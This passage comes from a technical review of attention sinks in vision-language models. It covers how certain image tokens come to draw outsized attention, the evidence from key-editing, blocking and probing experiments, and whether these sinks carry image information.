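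After the first encoder layer, the largest value in one of these tokens was 212.5, compared with 5.9 in an ordinary token. The medians were close, at 0.4 and 0.3. The largest value was about 530 times the median, which is too low to meet Sun and colleagues' definition of a massive activation, so Yin and colleagues don't count it as one.

The corner positions are best read as a property of SigLIP. Patches 26 and 28 come early in raster order, but causal attention can't be the reason they are outliers, because every patch in the encoder can attend to every other. Their positions also don't show where sinks form in the language model. Fan and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5's language model largely ignores its encoder's outliers. That encoder is CLIP, whose outliers move from image to image.

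### Isolated spikes and gradual preferences

A model could also favour some parts of the image gradually, without any sink. One possible cause is rotary position encoding, which Llama 2 and many other language models use to represent word order. It rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key that are m positions apart then becomes

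$$\operatorname{Re}\left[\sum_k c_k\, e^{i m \theta_k}\right]$$

Here c_k depends on the k-th pair of entries in the two vectors, and θ_k is the speed at which that pair rotates. When m is zero, the rotations have no effect. As m grows, the pairs turn by different amounts and their contributions partly cancel. Yin and colleagues use this to show that an upper bound on the sum tends to fall with distance.

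A falling upper bound doesn't mean that the sum falls steadily. Suppose that a query and a key match perfectly in three pairs, so each c_k is 1, and that the pairs rotate by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 radians per position:

| Distance m | Sum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.56 |

The sum is much smaller at a distance than at zero, but it is higher at 100 positions than at 30. Real heads have many more pairs, which smooths the curve, and training can give particular heads quite different preferences.

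In LLaVA-1.5, the first image patch is 575 positions further from the question than the last. If attention decays with distance, patches near the bottom of the image should receive more of it, because they are closest to the question. Yin and colleagues derive this decay for their method of grouping similar video patches, not for a language model's attention to an image, so their derivation makes a preference for the bottom of the image plausible but doesn't measure it.

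A gradual preference for patches nearer the question can't explain sinks, because neighbouring patches in a row are only one position apart, yet one can receive hundreds of times more attention than the next. Even if LLaVA-1.5 spread all its in-image attention evenly over the bottom row, each of the row's 24 patches would receive only 24 times the uniform share, which is below the attention rule's threshold of 100.

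A rule that takes the most-attended tokens lacks this protection and would select most of the bottom row for every question. Stable high attention in one region is therefore not enough to show that the region contains sinks.

### Depth profiles

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, massive activations emerge in image tokens at layer 2, and Kang and colleagues found visual sinks from the early layers through to the last. Their per-layer counts don't show whether the same tokens are sinks throughout. Fan and colleagues tracked individual tokens and found that the five image tokens most similar to the sequence's first token after layer 2 remained among the most similar in later layers. This suggests that sinks form early and stay at the same tokens.

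The newer models have different profiles. The table combines the LLaVA-1.5 result with those from *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, which applied the attention rule to images from V*. The last column gives the layer where sinks have the largest share of in-image attention, excluding the first quarter of layers.

| Model | Where sinks appear | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Layer 2 to the last layer | – |
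| Qwen3-VL-8B | About half depth to the penultimate layer | Layer 30 of 36 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | About half depth to the penultimate layer | Layer 29 of 36 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | About half depth to the penultimate layer | Layer 30 of 36 |
| Pixtral-12B | All layers except the first few | Layer 27 of 40 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Sliding-window layers | Layer 43 of 48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Sliding-window layers | Layer 36 of 42 |
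| Gemma-4-E2B | Sliding-window layers | Layer 28 of 35 |

In the last layer, the sinks no longer receive a large share of the in-image attention, except in Pixtral-12B, whose single sink still receives a third.

Visual sinks are reported at layer 2 in LLaVA-1.5 but at half depth in the Qwen3-based models, and this difference may be partly an effect of measurement. The LLaVA-1.5 result comes from hidden states, while the others come from attention. A token can acquire a massive activation many layers before it receives 100 times the uniform share of attention. Applying the sink-dimension score to every layer of Qwen3-VL would show whether its sinks form later or form early and only later draw this much attention.

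The sinks' share of in-image attention can also rise without any increase in attention to the sinks, if the question tokens attend less to the other patches. Most of the question tokens' attention goes outside the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink alone receives 74% of their total attention.

Where sinks appear in Gemma-4 depends more on the type of layer than on its depth. They appear only in the sliding-window layers, which are all but seven or eight of the total. In Gemma-4-12B they are present from layer 4, with a share close to that in the late layers.

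Gemma-4's early and late visual sinks may be different phenomena. The centred cosine between their keys and the text sink's key stays below 0.4 in the first quarter of the layers, then settles between 0.5 and 0.8 from about the middle onwards. The researchers did not test how this alignment develops.

### Which layers respond to the question

*SAGE* divides the language model's layers by whether their attention changes with the prompt. For one photograph, the middle layers attended to a menu board when the prompt asked the price of an espresso, to a clock when it asked the time, and more broadly when it asked for a description of the scene. Attention in the early and final layers barely changed.

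To measure how similar attention was across prompts, the researchers took the top 5% of image tokens by attention at each layer and computed the overlap between the sets for different prompts. They also stacked the attention logits from many prompts and decoding steps into a matrix and calculated how much of its squared magnitude a single pattern could account for, which would be 100% if every prompt produced the same pattern. The two measures correlated strongly across LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL on two benchmarks, with coefficients between 0.89 and 0.94.

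*SAGE* calls the stable regions prompt-invariant sinks, but neither measure isolates sinks. In LLaVA-1.5, the top 5% is about 29 tokens, roughly three times the number of sinks that Choi and colleagues counted, so most of these tokens must be ordinary. A gradual preference for one part of the image would also produce a high overlap. The matrix measure has a similar problem, because if every logit equals 5, a single pattern accounts for the whole matrix even though no token stands out.

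Low overlap doesn't show that sinks are absent either. Suppose a middle layer has ten sinks, all among the 29 most-attended tokens, and the other 19 change completely with the prompt. The two sets then share 10 of 48 distinct tokens, an overlap of 21%. Attention in middle layers can therefore change greatly with the question while the sinks stay in place. This reconciles *SAGE* with Kang and colleagues, who found sinks throughout the middle of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

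*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports a similar test on all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, using 150 images from five datasets. For each image, the test compared the eight most-attended tokens under the real question with the eight under an unrelated prompt. The overlap was lowest at layers 18 to 21, just past the middle of the model. Because each set has only eight tokens, a few fixed sinks strongly affect the overlap. The result therefore fits sinks that are still gaining strength halfway through the model and later dominate attention to the image.

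The most responsive layer can be further from the middle. In LLaVA-1.5, both of the measures in *SAGE* were lowest at layer 24. The experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model used that layer, which is about three quarters of the way through the model's 32 layers. A layer chosen in one model may therefore not transfer to another at the same relative depth.

Attention to the image in early layers may also vary little with the prompt for a reason unrelated to sinks. A token's query in the first layer depends only on that token and its position, because attention has not yet added information from the rest of the question. If two prompts end with the same template token, attention from that token to the image will be similar in the earliest layers. This can't explain the stable attention in the final layers, because by then the query can include information from the whole question. *SAGE* leaves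 open why the early and late layers differ from the middle ones.

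## What makes an image token become a sink?

A token draws attention from almost every query if its key matches almost all of them. The key is computed from the token's hidden state, so explaining visual sinks means explaining how an image patch gets a hidden state that produces such a key. Choi and colleagues describe two routes in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one starting in the vision encoder and the other in the language model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* starts from the keys of existing sinks and works backwards, in ten newer models that don't include LLaVA.

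### From a spike in the encoder to a long vector

A sink that forms in the vision encoder starts as one large value in a token's hidden state. Choi and colleagues plotted the hidden states of nine image tokens from one photograph as they passed through CLIP ViT-L/14. The largest values were a few units at encoder layer 2, but by layer 22, coordinate 650 had grown to the order of 100 in the sinks.

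The projector then removes the spike but keeps its effect. Its first step multiplies the encoder's output x by a weight matrix W, which amounts to adding up the columns of W in proportion to the entries of x:

$$Wx = x_{650}\,w_{650} + \sum_{d \neq 650} x_d\,w_d$$

Here w_d is column d of the matrix. Each column has an entry for every output coordinate, so a very large x_650 raises many outputs at once. A nonlinear function and a second matrix mix them further, and the projector has no residual connection to carry the original spike across. The token therefore enters the language model as a vector with a large norm but no dominant coordinate. Choi and colleagues observed this in their example photograph and based their explanation on the projector's architecture.

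The formula may also explain why encoder-born sinks from different photographs look alike. As x_650 grows, the output points more closely along w_650, which is the same column for every image. This would be consistent with Fan and colleagues' measurement of cosine similarity above 0.99 between the average encoder-born sinks of different images, although neither group tested the connection.

Encoder-born sinks must attract attention through the direction of their vectors. The language model normalises each hidden state before computing its key, so making the whole vector ten times longer leaves the key unchanged. Choi and colleagues link the attention that both kinds of sink receive to their large norms, but a uniform increase in a vector's length can't explain the attention it receives. They use the same property of normalisation to argue that rescaling tokens at the projector gives little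 control over attention in deeper layers.

Length does help preserve that direction. Each block adds an update to the hidden state, and an update of length 10 at a right angle turns a vector of length 20 by 27 degrees but a vector of length 200 by only 3 degrees. Fan and colleagues saw this effect in image tokens generally, which are much longer than text tokens when they enter LLaVA-1.5. When they shrank all image tokens to 1% of their length, the early layers changed the image tokens about as much as text tokens, and the model understood images less well. A sink that forms in the encoder is longer still, so early layers should change its direction even less.

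### From an ordinary token to the text sink's dimensions

Some image tokens become sinks only in the language model. They look ordinary when they leave the vision encoder, but by layer 2 of the language model they have massive activations in the sink dimensions. Choi and colleagues found that, across 300 images, the number of these sinks stayed stable from layer 2 to the last layer.

They state that early feed-forward blocks write these values and that the residual stream preserves them. For this they cite Kang and colleagues, who report that visual sinks and the first token have massive activations in the same coordinates. That resemblance suggests a shared mechanism but doesn't show which block is responsible.

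Fan and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the future sinks and the first token after every attention and feed-forward block in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The similarity rose sharply after the second feed-forward block, leaving the vectors pointing in almost the same direction. When they skipped that block for the sink tokens only, the sinks became much less similar to the first token and received much less total attention.

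This is good evidence that the second feed-forward block helps turn these tokens into sinks. It may not act alone, because the similarity had begun to emerge after the first feed-forward block and the second attention block. Attention to the sinks also fell without disappearing, so either the remaining similarity still attracted some attention or the tokens attract it in another way too.

The evidence for the individual steps in LLaVA-1.5-7B is uneven:

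| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Coordinate 650 spikes in the encoder | Activations from 300 images |
| The projector spreads the spike | One example image, plus reasoning from the architecture |
| The language model's sink dimensions spike at layer 2 | Activations from 300 images |
| The second feed-forward block aligns the token with the text sink | Similarity after each block, and an experiment that skips the block |
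| The residual stream preserves the spike | Stable counts to the last layer; the mechanism comes from work on text models |
| The spike gives the token a key like the text sink's | Inference from text models |

In text models, the first token reaches the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies because it can attend only to itself. An image token can also attend to the system prompt and to all earlier patches, so something else must bring it to that direction. Full stops and line breaks, which attend heavily to themselves in early layers, are a closer parallel. Measuring how much image tokens that later become sinks attend to themselves in the first two layers would show whether the parallel holds.

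### Do encoder-born sinks attract attention?

Choi and colleagues found that sinks that arise in the encoder and sinks that arise in the language model both received much more attention per token than ordinary image tokens. They measured attention from the final input token to each group of image tokens on 300 GQA images, averaging over heads and images at every layer. The pattern also appeared in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has a different encoder and language model.

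Fan and colleagues concluded the opposite for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They report that the language model "largely disregards" sinks from the vision encoder and that visual sinks come from the language model's own dynamics. They don't give an attention figure to support this.

The two groups studied the same model, so the difference probably comes from how they defined and compared the tokens:

| | Choi and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
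|---|---|---|
| Rule for an encoder-born sink | Coordinate 650 of at least 60 | Norm of the whole vector above 75 |
| Encoder layer | Second to last, just before the projector | Last |
| Attention measured from | Final input token | Not specified |
| Result | More attention than ordinary tokens, over 32 layers | Little attention, with no figure |

The layer matters because LLaVA-1.5 passes the second-to-last layer's output to the projector, so the language model would not receive a high norm that a token develops only in the last layer. Most tokens with a large spike should still meet both rules, because a vector with a value of 75 in one coordinate has a norm of at least 75.

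The results are also compatible if encoder-born sinks receive more attention than ordinary tokens but far less than the strongest sinks. Suppose an ordinary token gets 0.05% of a query's attention, an encoder-born sink 0.2% and a language-model-born sink 2%. The encoder-born sink then gets four times as much attention as the ordinary token, which supports one conclusion, and a tenth as much as the language-model-born sink, which supports the other.

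The two groups may also overlap, since an encoder-born sink may later develop massive activations in the language model. Choi and colleagues' counts allow for about two such tokens per image. These tokens could attract attention through the language model's own mechanism and raise the average for the whole encoder-born group. However, Fan and colleagues compared both kinds of sink with the first token and reported the sharp alignment only for those born in the language model. Splitting the encoder-born sinks by their activations at layer 2 would settle the question.

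Choi and colleagues have the better-documented evidence, since they report their sample, their query token and a result for every layer. Their results show that sinks originating in the vision encoder receive extra attention in LLaVA-1.5, but not that this origin causes the extra attention.

### Keys that point the same way as the text sink's

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* proposes that, regardless of where a sink comes from, an image token becomes one when its key points in the same direction as the text sink's key. Most queries already match that direction, so they match the image token too.

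Massive activations are one way to produce such a key. Suppose that an image token and the text sink both have a large value in the same coordinate, with the same sign, and that the rest of their hidden states are unrelated. If their sink-dimension scores are φ₁ and φ₂, the cosine between the two hidden states is

$$\cos = \frac{\varphi_1 \varphi_2}{D}$$

where D is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates and a text sink close to the maximum score of 64, an image token with a score of 60 has a cosine of 0.94. At the threshold of 20 that Kang and colleagues use, the cosine is only 0.31. This may be why some of the tokens above their threshold attract little attention. The calculation is only a guide, because the language model's learned weights can strengthen or weaken the shared coordinate before it reaches the key.

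The researchers tested whether the key's direction causes the attention by editing keys in Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. They edited one layer per model, the layer where its sinks were strongest, on 20 images from V*. The first experiment removed the text sink's direction from the sinks' keys. With û as the text sink's key scaled to length one, the edit was

$$k' = k - (k \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}$$

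The match with a query q then becomes

$$q \cdot k' = q \cdot k - (k \cdot \hat{u})(q \cdot \hat{u})$$

The edit therefore takes away exactly the part of the match that came from the shared direction. For comparison, the researchers removed a random direction instead. The second experiment replaced the keys of eight randomly chosen image tokens with the text sink's key, or with a random key of the same length. These are the resulting shares of in-image attention:

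| Model | Sinks before | Text sink's direction removed | Random direction removed | Eight tokens with the text sink's key | Eight tokens with a random key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 0% | 66% | 97% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0% | 74% | 95% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% | 0% | 35% | 96% | 9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49% | 25% | 49% | 91% | 64% |

In the three models built on Qwen3, removing the direction eliminated attention to the sinks. The eight random tokens had received almost no attention before the edit and received nearly all of it afterwards.

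The second experiment confirms that the text sink's key works equally well at an image position, but it provides little evidence about how natural sinks acquire their keys. Its result could largely be predicted from the text sink's share of attention. A token with the text sink's key matches every query as well as the text sink does, so it must receive the same weight. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink holds 74% of the question's attention, which leaves at most 26% for the rest of the image. Ignoring differences between heads, eight copies of the key would have a combined weight of 592 (8 × 74) against at most 26, so they should take at least 96% of the in-image attention. The measured share is close to this, at 97%.

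The removal experiment is more useful because the sinks' keys could have attracted attention through some other component. Its control is weak, though, because a random direction barely overlaps with any key, so removing it hardly changes the key, whereas the sinks' keys lie mostly along the text sink's direction. A fairer control would have moved each key in a random direction by the same distance that removing the text sink's direction moved it.

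#### Why removal only half worked in Pixtral

Pixtral-12B's image sink kept 25% of the in-image attention after the edit because the model's other image keys point away from the text sink's key, with an average centred cosine of −0.59. Removing the text sink's key direction from the image sink's key left it neutral, so it still matched the queries better than the other image keys did.

A made-up image with 1,000 tokens shows the effect. Each token's logit is the component of its key along the text sink's direction, and everything else is equal:

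| | Ordinary tokens | Sink | Sink's share before | Share with its component at 0 | Share with its component at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary keys neutral | 0 | 8 | 75% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary keys point away | −5 | 3 | 75% | 13% | 0.1% |

Two experiments confirmed this explanation. Setting the sink's component to the median of the image keys, instead of zero, reduced its share from 49% to 0%. Removing the direction from random non-sink tokens raised their share from 0% to 56%. The same edit had no effect in Qwen3-VL-8B, where ordinary image keys are already close to neutral. This also accounts for the 64% that random keys received in Pixtral. Moving those keys to the median component as well reduced their share to 1%.

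The Pixtral results imply that an image key attracts attention when it lies further along the text sink's direction than the other image keys do. The same key could therefore be a sink in one model and an ordinary token in another.

#### How far the key experiments reach

Twenty images from one benchmark are a small sample, but effects as large as a change from 68% to 0% are unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain. Pixtral's sink received 49% of the in-image attention in this sample, compared with 76% in the paper's main count. In InternVL3.5-8B, five of the 20 images had no token that met the experiment's criterion.

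The choice of models limits the result more than the number of images does. All four models already had strong sinks, and three use Qwen3. None of the key experiments included LLaVA-1.5, the model in which Choi and colleagues traced the two routes, so sinks that form in the encoder may attract attention through a different direction.

Gemma-4 appears to be an exception within the paper's own results. The keys of its sinks also align with the text sink's key, though less closely than in the other models. The researchers later applied a version of the edit to Gemma-4, using the median as the target, and its strongest image tokens kept nearly all their attention. The largest share of attention on a single token fell from 15% to 13% in the 12B model, from 32% to 30% in E4B and from 41% to 39% in E2B. This may be partly because the edit only changes keys with a centred cosine above 0.5, which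 misses Gemma-4's early sinks. Alignment still identifies Gemma-4's late-layer sinks, but no one has shown that it causes the attention they receive.

### The same encoder with two language models

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* argues that whether a multimodal model has sinks depends largely on its language model. Its main evidence is a comparison of InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which share a vision encoder. Sinks receive 2% of in-image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, a difference the shared encoder can't explain.

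Both models have a strong text sink, which takes 62% of the question's attention in InternVL3-8B and 65% in InternVL3.5-8B. The difference between them is therefore in the image keys. In InternVL3-8B, on average, fewer than one token per image has a key that aligns closely with the text sink's key.

The comparison, however, changes the prompt as well as the language model and the training. InternVL3.5-8B ran with a system prompt that turns on its reasoning mode, whereas InternVL3-8B was told to think step by step. The system prompt comes before the image, so image tokens can attend to it, and its wording can change their hidden states. The researchers warn that all their figures depend on the prompt.

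Results from other models make it unlikely that the prompt alone is the explanation. InternVL3.5-2B had only one weak sink, at 8%, with the same reasoning prompt, while Qwen3-VL-8B reached 66% with no system prompt. Using Qwen3 isn't sufficient to produce a strong sink either, because the share in Qwen3-based models ranges from 8% to 73%. The language model clearly matters, but its size and its training on images must matter too. Training the same encoder on the same data with two different language models would isolate the language model's effect.

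### When the text sink is out of reach

In Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, the question's tokens can't attend to the text sink. If idle heads must still attend to something, image tokens are among the few options left.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* tested this by shrinking the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, which brought the whole prompt within the window. The researchers used the same 100 V* images and the same prompt at both sizes. The table gives shares of the question's attention in the sliding-window layers:

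| Model | Text before the image | Whole image | Strongest image token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% → 38% | 55% → 19% | 21% → 7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0% → 37% | 51% → 16% | 16% → 3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% → 49% | 60% → 14% | 10% → 3% |

Once the question tokens could attend to the opening text, a third to a half of their attention went to it. The strongest image token lost at least two thirds of the attention it had received.

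Gemma-4's image sinks seem to substitute for the opening text as a whole. This differs slightly from the paper's conclusion that they substitute for a text sink the model can't reach. In the paper's measurements, that text sink received little of the attention that moved, and most of that attention spread over the rest of the opening text.

The smaller image also complicates the result. Fewer image tokens would receive less total attention even if no more text entered the attention window, and each token now covers a larger part of the picture. The drop in the strongest token's figures is harder to explain by token count alone, since fewer competing tokens should increase its weight. The drop is also larger than the opening text can directly explain. Adding tokens to a softmax reduces all other weights by the same factor, so text that takes 38% of the attention should lower the strongest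 token in Gemma-4-E2B from 21% to 13%, but it fell to 7%. The heads that relied most on image sinks may have moved the most attention to the text, which would not be visible in the averages. Alternatively, the coarser image may have weakened the sinks directly. Keeping the image at 261 tokens and using filler text to push the opening text out of the window again would separate these effects.

Gemma-4's full-attention layers, which can attend to the text sink, lack strong image sinks. This supports the same conclusion without a change in image size, but it isn't a controlled experiment either, because those layers have different learned weights.

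Visual sinks can form even when question tokens can attend to the text sink. In Qwen3-VL and Pixtral, question tokens can do so in every layer, yet these models have some of the strongest visual sinks. Image tokens in Gemma-4 seem to act as sinks where the text sink is out of reach, while in the other models they share that role with the text sink.

### Rotary position encoding

Another proposed cause is rotary position encoding, which tends to weaken the match between distant tokens. *What Drives Attention Sinks?* (Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues, *Information Processing & Management*, 2026) attributes visual sinks to "rotary decay", according to the summary in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. The subtitle of Zhang's paper names both rotary encoding and massive activations, and the two could work together.

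Rotary decay is unlikely to be the complete explanation because it is too gradual to single out individual patches. It would also affect InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B alike, since both of their language models use rotary encoding, but only InternVL3.5-8B has strong sinks.

The experiments that edited tokens' keys are the most direct evidence against distance from the question as the explanation. Eight random tokens became sinks when they received the text sink's key, and existing sinks lost their attention when the shared direction was removed from their keys. None of these edits changed a token's distance from the question. Text-only models provide further evidence that sinks don't require rotary encoding. GPT-2 uses a different position encoding and has sinks, and a small attention network formed one with no position encoding.

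Rotary encoding may still constrain what a sink's key can look like, without causing the sink. A sink has to match queries at many distances. In Llama 2, the fastest pair of key entries rotates by 1 radian per position and the slowest by about 0.0001. Across the 575 positions between the first and last patches in LLaVA-1.5, the slowest pair turns by only 0.07 radians, which weakens its match by about 0.2%. A pair that rotates by 0.1 radians per position makes nine full turns over that distance. A key that relies on the slow pairs can therefore match queries almost anywhere in the sequence. Measuring how visual sinks' keys divide their length between fast and slow pairs would test this idea.

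### Why these patches, and when in training?

None of these accounts fully explains why particular patches become sinks. In LLaVA-1.5, the tokens that will become sinks in the language model already have nearly the same vector in every image when they leave the projector. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that training teaches the model to select a small, consistent set of image tokens as sinks. Their interpretation doesn't explain why the encoder and projector give this vector to some patches and not to others that look equally plain.

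Choi and colleagues label individual sinks in only one photograph. Six of the seven labelled sinks are in the leftmost quarter of the image, at widely separated heights. Sinks may tend to form near the start of each row, or the left side of that photograph may contain the plainest patches.

The explanation may also differ between models. Fan and colleagues looked for groups of repeated vectors in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL and did not find the pattern they had seen in LLaVA-1.5. Yet Qwen3-VL has strong sinks. They may start as varied tokens that converge only inside the language model, or there may be too few of them (about four in 3,300 tokens) to appear in an analysis of large groups. Comparing the input vectors of Qwen3-VL's sinks across images would distinguish these possibilities.

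It is also unclear when visual sinks form during training, because all of this evidence comes from finished models. The sink dimensions of LLaVA-1.5-7B come from Llama 2, so the language model had a direction for sinks before it processed any images. LLaVA-1.5's training first updated only the projector, then the projector and language model together. Visual sinks could have appeared as soon as image tokens entered the language model, when the projector learned to produce them, or only in the joint stage. Counting sinks in checkpoints saved before, between and after these stages would show which happened.

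## Do visual sinks carry information about the image?

A visual sink could receive most of the attention to an image and add almost nothing to the answer, because a token's key and value are separate. Kang and colleagues concluded that visual sinks behave this way. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, however, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) concluded that sinks formed in the vision encoder summarize the image and help the language model reason.

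Saying that a sink carries information can mean three things: image content can be decoded from its hidden state, other tokens take in this content through attention, or the model's answer depends on it. A hidden state can encode the number of objects in a form that no attention head passes on. A sink can also pass on content without affecting the answer, because ordinary patches supply the same content.

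### Large weights and small values

Kang and colleagues measured how much image token j adds to the residual stream of text token i through one attention head:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \rVert$$

Here α is the attention weight, x_j is the image token's hidden state, and W_OV combines the head's value matrix with the matrix that maps the head's output back into the residual stream. The double bars mean the length of the vector inside them.

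A made-up example shows how a large weight can produce a small contribution:

| | Attention weight | Length of the value after the output matrix | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual sink | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Patch showing the object | 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Sink with a value of ordinary length | 0.20 | 10 | 2.00 |

On an attention map, the visual sink looks ten times as important as the patch showing the object, but it adds half as much to the text token because its value vector is much shorter.

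Kang and colleagues found that visual sinks contributed significantly less than other image tokens. The sinks' value vectors must therefore be short enough to more than offset the extra attention they receive. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Luo and colleagues measured about eight times as much attention per token for sinks that arise in the language model as for ordinary image tokens, so those sinks' value vectors would have to be about one-eighth as long even to contribute equally.

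*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* measured the contribution of all visual sinks together, as a fraction of a head's whole output:

$$\frac{\lVert \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j \rVert}$$

S is the set of visual sinks, and the sum in the denominator covers every token that token i can attend to, including text. The table gives averages over heads at the layer where each model's sinks are strongest. The last column gives the cosine between the output with and without the sinks' contribution, where 1 means no change in direction.

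| Model | Sinks' share of in-image attention | Sinks' contribution, relative to the output | Text sink's contribution, relative to the output | Cosine with and without the sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% | 66% | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 13% | 52% | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% | 38% | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% | 49% | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 120% | 0% | 0.67 |
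| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 100% | 0% | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 107% | 0% | 0.02 |

In the four full-attention models, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the in-image attention but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median image token's. These vectors also pointed in a similar direction to the text sink's value vector, with a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with a median of −0.1 for image tokens. The sinks therefore add mostly what the text sink already supplies. On the high-resolution photographs in HR-Bench, the sinks' contributions to the output were within 1 percentage point of those above.

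The 70% and 11% figures have different bases, which makes the gap between them look larger than it is. The 70% is the sinks' share of the attention to the image alone, while the 11% is their contribution relative to an output that includes text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the whole image gets at most 26% of the question's attention, so the sinks get at most 18%, which is much closer to 11%.

Comparing the sinks with the other image tokens is fairer, and it still suggests that the sinks contribute little. The other image tokens share at most 8% of the attention, but their values are more than ten times as long as those of the sinks. If a typical image value has length 1, the sinks contribute less than 0.018 and the other image tokens up to 0.08. The other tokens contribute less than 0.08 to the extent that their values point in different directions and cancel.

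The high cosines add little to this evidence because they follow from the small contributions. Removing a vector with 11% of the output's length can turn the output by at most about 6 degrees, so the cosine must be at least about 0.994, which is the value measured in Qwen3-VL-8B. The overlap with the text sink's value direction is better evidence that the sinks' contribution is redundant.

The length of a contribution can't rule out an effect on the answer either. A contribution of 11% could contain a detail that decides between two answers, and a much larger one could be the same for every image.

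### The exception in Gemma-4

Gemma-4's sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and they dominate the output of the sliding-window layers where they occur. In Gemma-4-12B, their contribution is 120% as long as the output itself, which is possible because the contributions of other tokens partly cancel it. In Gemma-4-E2B, the output without the sinks is nearly perpendicular to the original output.

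Question tokens can't attend to the text sink in these layers, so the text sink contributes nothing. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* concludes that the model reads its image sinks. This is well supported in the sense that the image sinks determine most of what attention adds in these layers.

A visual sink with a large-norm value vector doesn't necessarily supply image content. It could add nearly the same vector for every image, acting as a constant that later blocks rely on. Comparing the sinks' value vectors across images would distinguish such a constant from a summary of the image, and probing them for objects or colours would also help.

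Researchers edited the keys of the sinks in Gemma-4, but the results don't clearly show whether the model's answers depend on the sinks. They measured the change in the model's probabilities for the first answer token using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. In Gemma-4-12B, the divergence was 0.53 on V*, but only 0.002 on the 4K photographs of HR-Bench and 0.085 on the 8K ones. The researchers have not found the cause of this difference. The strongest image tokens also kept most of the attention they received before the edit, so a small change in the output wouldn't show that the sinks are unnecessary.

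### Blocking attention to the sinks

Kang and colleagues tested whether answers depend on visual sinks by blocking attention from text tokens to the sinks. For comparison, they blocked attention to the same number of random image tokens. Blocking the sinks had little effect on performance, while blocking random tokens lowered it significantly.

This is the most direct evidence that answers don't depend on what text tokens read from the sinks. But image tokens could still attend to the sinks, so a patch that comes after a sink in raster order could pick up its content and pass it to the text tokens. Blocking attention to the sinks from every token would prevent this.

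The drop for random tokens is surprisingly large if the sink-dimension score flags about as many tokens as Choi and colleagues counted in LLaVA-1.5-7B, roughly ten of 576. With that many blocked, the text could still attend to more than 98% of the image tokens. The contrast between the two conditions depends on the random-token result, but the result for the sinks doesn't.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports another test of dependence, using a method that speeds up a model by discarding image tokens. The researchers ranked Qwen3-VL-8B's image tokens by the attention they received at layer 20 and kept only the top half or quarter from that layer on. Ranking by the original attention kept the sinks. Ranking after removing the sinks' extra attention dropped them when only a quarter of the tokens remained. The model gave identical answers in every setting, with 73% accuracy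 on V*.

The researchers take this as evidence that dropping the sinks changes nothing. But the same test discarded up to three quarters of the image without changing an answer, so it is equally strong evidence that most ordinary patches are useless. The question tokens may already have collected the image information they need by layer 20. A test can show that sinks are useless only if it can detect the loss of useful tokens, which Kang and colleagues at least try to establish with their comparison to random tokens.

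### What probes recover from sinks

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the image from a hidden state. If it predicts the property well on new images, the hidden state contains information about that property. Luo and colleagues used probes on encoder-born sinks from MS-COCO photographs, before the sinks entered the language model.

For each photograph, they averaged the encoder's sink tokens into one vector. The comparison vector was the average of five random tokens that weren't sinks. Each of the four tasks had 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples:

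| Property | Chance | CLIP, ordinary tokens | CLIP, sinks | SigLIP, ordinary tokens | SigLIP, sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category (10 options) | 10% | 51.2% | 86.5% | 64.7% | 85.0% |
| Brightness (4 levels) | 25% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 51.5% | 72.2% |
| Number of objects (1 to 4) | 25% | 44.7% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 59.9% |
| Quadrant containing the object | 25% | 29.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 34.5% |

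The sinks do much better on object category and overall brightness, and moderately better on counting. They contain little recoverable information about the object's location. CLIP's 1.5-point difference on that task could easily be chance, given only 1,000 test examples. Overall, the results match Darcet and colleagues' aircraft test on DINOv2.

Choi and colleagues then asked whether such content remains inside the language model. They trained probes at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B using CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured objects. The probes predicted the number of objects, the size of the largest object (grouped into five bins), and which of eight colours and three shapes were present.

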